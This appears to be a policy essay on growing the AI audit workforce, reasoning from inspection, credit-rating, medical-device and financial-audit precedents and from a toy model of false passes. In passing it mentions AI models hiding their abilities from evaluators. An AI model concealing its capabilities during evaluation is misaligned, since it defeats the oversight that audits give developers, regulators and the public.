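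Nobody has measured the effects of inexperience and client pressure on AI audits. The best comparison may be with factory inspections. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied almost 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when their teams had less experience or training, and also when the factory paid for the audit. The study counted only reported violations, so some of the factories that paid may have been better run. But it suggests that inexperience and client pressure can both weaken audits in the same industry.

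Ibanez and Toffel (2020) found in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* that food-safety inspectors reported fewer violations with each additional inspection they did in a day. A supervisor who reviews one AI audit after another may tire in the same way. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the field can supply encourages auditors to cut corners.

### Credit ratings before 2008

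Client pressure was strong at the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, because banks could take their business elsewhere. In 2006, Moody's, one of the largest agencies, gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, according to the official US inquiry into the crisis. It later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated securities. The agencies were experienced and, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, had official government status.

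Overstretched staff probably contributed, along with client pressure. In 2008 American securities regulators found that some rating agencies had struggled with the growing number and complexity of deals. More competition may also have made ratings worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share from the two leaders, the leaders' corporate bond ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults.

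For AI, this suggests that where new recruits go matters. If METR hires 20 more people, developers have no more organizations to choose from, but if those people start five firms that compete for developers' business, a developer that dislikes one firm's findings has more alternatives.

AI evaluators already feel some of this pressure. Rif Saurous of METR described "soft pressure" in testimony reported by CalMatters. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the auditor registry, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A ban on fees wouldn't help METR, which charges AI companies nothing, because the pressure comes from developers' control over access.

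The comparison with ratings is imperfect. A bank usually needed a rating to sell its securities, but most developers can release a model without an audit, so an unhappy developer can go without one. Bad ratings also became obvious when borrowers stopped paying, whereas an auditor's mistaken report that a model isn't hiding its abilities might go unnoticed for years. There is no evidence that OpenAI shopped for leniency when it chose its first embedded evaluators, and its agreement with Apollo Research, as quoted by thezvi, rules out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

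### Medical devices

The European Union tightened its rules for medical-device certifiers, known as notified bodies, after the PIP breast-implant scandal. A regulation that took full effect in May 2021 made them reapply for permission to certify devices and meet stricter requirements for staff and expertise. More than 50 bodies had worked under the old rules. Only 18 had permission under the new ones in 2020, and 25 in 2021, according to *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the bodies' trade association.

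Manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) counted 21,376 old certificates still valid in March 2023, about four-fifths of which were due to expire in 2024. By then the EU had 36 notified bodies under the new rules and 26 more applications in progress, only three of them at an advanced stage. The European Commission (2023) feared shortages of life-saving devices and proposed extending the deadlines to 2027 or 2028. According to the legal text on EU Monitor, higher-risk devices got the earlier deadline as a compromise between limited capacity and patient safety.

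The number of bodies recovered without a return to the old entry rules, reaching 42 in 2023. The European Commission (2025) counted 51 in March 2025, though that total includes bodies that certify only diagnostic tests. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the number of certificates doubled in 2024 and grew by about 45% in 2025, to 16,453. But manufacturers had submitted 25,978 applications under the main device regulation by the end of 2025, according to ECA Academy's *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR*.

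More assessors would have removed only part of the delay. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, most notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to certify a device and its maker's quality system, and the manufacturer accounted for 58% of that time on average. If a notified body doubled its speed, a 15-month certification would still take about 12 months. Incomplete applications were the most common reason for refusal, at 39%.

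The extension also penalised bodies that had prepared for the original deadline. They had invested in staff and expertise, but many manufacturers then slowed or stopped their applications, according to a summary of the bodies' complaints by the consultancy Emergo by UL. California could do the same to AI evaluators if it announced compulsory audits and then postponed them after firms had hired staff.

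A count of licensed AI auditors could also be misleading. By the end of 2025, two of the 41 device bodies in the Team-NB survey had issued more than 1,000 certificates each, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. If AI auditing follows the same pattern, most licensed organisations might do little of the work.

The device figures measure capacity and delay, so they can't show whether the newer bodies were worse at finding defects or whether the stricter rules protected patients. Delay also has different consequences in AI, because a device with an old certificate had at least passed an earlier assessment, while a new frontier model whose audit is delayed may never have had an independent check.

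### Defence contractors

The US Defense Department's cybersecurity programme introduced a mandate before it had the workforce to carry it out. The department estimated that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside assessment to win certain contracts. Because certificates last three years, that means about 25,500 assessments a year. In autumn 2025, fewer than 100 organisations were authorised to conduct them. If 100 organisations shared the work equally, each would need to complete about five assessments a week.

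The department spread the requirement over three years, and outside assessments are due to become a condition of many contracts from 10 November 2026. It requires the person leading an assessment to have at least five years' experience in cybersecurity. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has raised concerns about the supply of assessors.

Frontier AI has a handful of developers, not tens of thousands of contractors, so it needs far fewer evaluators than defence needs assessors. But each evaluator is harder to train because they may have to invent the test, while most defence assessors check companies against the same 110 security requirements. Phasing in requirements should therefore work for AI too, but a short course in a standard checklist wouldn't produce enough competent evaluators. As with medical devices, there appear to be no published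 figures on how many serious weaknesses defence assessors miss.

### Occupational licences

Research gives limited support for using demanding licences to guard against any risks of fast recruitment. In a 2015 White House review, *Occupational Licensing*, stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of 12 studies. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from states with strict and lenient rules for dentists. Recruits from the strict states didn't have healthier teeth, but dental care there cost more.

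Midwifery in the early twentieth-century United States is an encouraging exception. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson et al., 2020) found that licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by about 7%. Midwives' training varied widely at the time, and some of the knowledge they lacked, such as how to prevent infection, was simple to teach and test.

As in early midwifery, experts and complete beginners can both offer AI audits. A licence that excluded people who don't know to compare version numbers would probably help. A licence that required a general degree or tested methods nobody has validated would be much less likely to help. Most of this research concerns services such as dental care, where customers can judge part of the result themselves. Users of an AI audit usually can't, which strengthens the case for some minimum standard.

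### A model with 200 systems

Suppose there are 200 AI systems with one serious defect each. Experienced auditors have time to check only 100 of them, and they miss 10% of the defects in those. That leaves 110 defects undiscovered, 10 in the audited systems and 100 in the systems nobody checked.

The field then recruits enough new auditors to check the other 100 systems, and the new auditors miss 30% of the defects. Undiscovered defects fall from 110 to 40. But all 40 are now in systems that passed an audit, so false passes rise from 10 to 40.

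A false pass can be worse than no audit, because people rely on it. Count the harm from a defect in an unaudited system as 1, and call the harm from a false pass *h*. The total harm is then:

- 100 + 10*h* without the new auditors;
- 40*h* with them.

Recruitment does more harm than good only if 40*h* is greater than 100 + 10*h*, which means *h* must be more than about 3.3. This threshold is 1 divided by the new auditors' miss rate. If they missed half the defects, recruitment would do more harm than good once a false pass was more than twice as bad as no audit. If they became as good as the experienced auditors, the threshold would rise to ten times as bad.

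*h* depends on how people react to a pass. Suppose ten hospitals buy an unaudited system with a hidden defect. Half find the defect through their own checks, so it harms patients at the other five. Now suppose a false pass leads ten more hospitals to buy the system. If all 20 keep doing their own checks, the defect harms patients at ten, and *h* is 2. If they stop checking because the system passed, it harms patients at all 20, and *h* is 4. The same inexperienced auditors can therefore reduce harm if hospitals keep checking but increase it if they stop.

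For frontier models, *h* may be fairly low now, because developers can release a model whatever an auditor finds. It would probably rise if a pass became a legal condition of release or a strong defence in court, because regulators, customers and judges would rely more on the pass. A government that gives audits more legal force should therefore require more of auditors.

The miss rates are invented, since nobody has published real ones for AI auditors. The model also assumes that every system has a defect, which is unrealistic but doesn't affect the threshold, because if only one system in ten had a defect, every figure in the comparison would fall by the same proportion. The model leaves out false alarms, which could delay safe and useful systems.

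### The cost of supervision

Experienced auditors who supervise newcomers have less time for their own audits. Suppose supervision lowers the newcomers' miss rate from 30% to 20% but takes a fifth of the experienced auditors' time, so they check 80 systems instead of 100.

| | Unaudited systems | False passes | Undiscovered defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new auditors | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| New auditors without supervision | 0 | 40 | 40 |
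| New auditors with supervision | 20 | 28 | 48 |

Supervision leaves more defects undiscovered but produces fewer false passes. It is worthwhile if a false pass is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as no audit. With supervision, hiring new auditors does more good than harm until *h* reaches about 4.4, compared with 3.3 without it.

But if the supervisors have too many trainees and only skim their reports, they still lose a fifth of their time, while the new auditors continue to miss 30% of the defects. This leaves 20 systems unaudited and produces 38 false passes. That is better than no supervision only if a false pass is more than ten times as harmful as no audit. An organisation that can't supervise trainees properly would usually do better to hire fewer of them or give them work that needs less supervision.

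Supervising new recruits should take less of experienced auditors' time as the recruits learn. Once trainees can work alone, their supervisors return to full-time auditing, and some of the trainees can supervise the next group. But if trainees leave to work for an AI developer after a year, experienced auditors have to start again with their replacements.

### Safeguards for a growing field

The cheapest safeguard is probably to limit what new auditors may do. Suppose that a defect in half of the 200 systems would do ten times as much harm as a defect in the other half. If the experienced auditors audit the more dangerous half, the total harm from false passes is 130*h*. If the newcomers audit that half, the total is 310*h*. Assigning the more dangerous systems to experienced auditors more than halves the harm without any extra training.

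Limits on an audit's scope help only if the audit report states them. A new auditor might compare a developer's release records with its policy and find no problem, and a customer might then think the whole system had passed. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state the level of assurance it provides. They think the field could probably offer broad coverage at the lower levels fairly soon, but couldn't immediately meet demand for the highest.

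An inspector can easily check a limit on trainees per supervisor, but a supervisor with only two trainees may still be too busy to read their work. The inspector should ask for a log of the hours spent on review and the errors it caught. Some work may not need close supervision. When American states let nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) work without a doctor's oversight, the price of routine child check-ups fell, and Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found no increase in infant deaths. For AI, this supports giving newcomers more freedom with routine checks, but not with a test for biological weapons.

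Repeat audits can catch errors that supervisors miss. In the model, if experienced auditors repeated ten of the new auditors' 100 audits, each repeat would have a 27% chance of exposing a false pass, and the chance of finding none would be about 4%. If one system in ten had a serious defect, the chance of finding none would rise to about 76%, even though the new auditors were no better. Finding no false passes is therefore weak evidence of skill when serious defects are rare, and a proficiency test with planted defects measures skill better.

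Repeat evaluations also need funding that is safe from budget cuts. The pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would put part of its money into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations and responding to incidents. Neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original evaluators could veto that work.

Published error rates would let clients avoid careless auditors, but could also discourage auditors from taking difficult cases. Heart surgeons seem to have responded this way. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003) found that after public reports on surgeons' death rates appeared in New York and Pennsylvania, surgeons chose healthier patients and the sickest patients did worse. An AI evaluator might similarly avoid models that are good at hiding their abilities. Publishing results from a standard set of test cases would be fairer, because every auditor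 would face the same difficulty. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should also share their work so that others can judge its quality.

Financial auditing has the best evidence on inspection. For years, some countries refused to let the American Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspect auditors on their territory. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the Board could inspect with auditors it couldn't. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in the client's controls.

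Inspections also show that long training doesn't guarantee good work. In 2023 the same board found that in 46% of the audits it reviewed, the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct, so the figure isn't a false-pass rate. These auditors had passed professional exams and worked under experienced partners, so AI evaluators will need inspection even if they enter the field slowly.

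Inspectors need the power to remove auditors who repeatedly fail. After the American energy company Enron collapsed, clients abandoned its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Scholl noted that governments have since been reluctant to lose another large firm. A regulator with three AI evaluators on its list would find it very hard to remove one, but a regulator with 15 could do so without halting audits across the industry. Fast recruitment can therefore make standards easier to enforce, as long as the new evaluators are good enough to take over the removed firm's work.

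### Scholl's case against an audit market

Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want them to compete. In the version that Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes, the government sets standards for how safe AI systems must be, and licensed IVOs compete to check whether systems meet them. Developers who choose to take part get a trusted sign of safety and more certainty about their legal position.

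Scholl thinks an IVO in this market that does more than the government's minimum would lose business to one that doesn't, because developers want their certificates quickly and cheaply. Customers may not demand stricter audits either. People who buy a building usually want strict fire rules because their own property could burn, but people who buy an AI system may not pay for the harm it does to others. They might even prefer a developer that spends its money on features instead of compliance.

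Assigning IVOs to developers at random could remove the market's incentive for leniency. Scholl argues that it would also remove the market's main advantage, which is the competition that was supposed to make IVOs improve their methods.

In the model's terms, Scholl is worried about both the miss rate and *h*. If client pressure led all auditors to pass 60% of defects, an audit would do more harm than good once a false pass was more than about 1.7 times as bad as no audit. Experience wouldn't help, because the auditors would be ignoring defects they had found.

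Defenders of independent verification reply that the alternative is to trust the developers. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public knew about that summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have discovered them. This is a strong argument for outside checks, but it doesn't show that developers should choose who carries them out. Freedman, who heads Fathom, also has a stake in the answer.

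Other supporters accept much of Scholl's criticism. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may approve them without proper scrutiny, and suggest that insurers or regulators could pay instead. They don't recommend a particular system because there is so little evidence about which ones work. Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay into a fund whose administrator selects, assigns and pays the IVOs. The fund would also give grants for training and new methods. This answers Scholl's objection to random assignment fairly well, because evaluators could earn money from better methods without pleasing a developer.

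An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence that such a system can work. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. For about half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated a sample of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

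The auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so lack of skill can't have been the main problem. The experiment changed several things at once, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect came from random assignment alone.

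Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI. Any trained auditor in Gujarat could measure the smoke from a chimney, but AI evaluators specialise. An administrator would have to choose at random among the evaluators qualified for each kind of test, and some specialities may have only one or two. Until more are recruited, developers and officials will know in advance who is likely to get the job.
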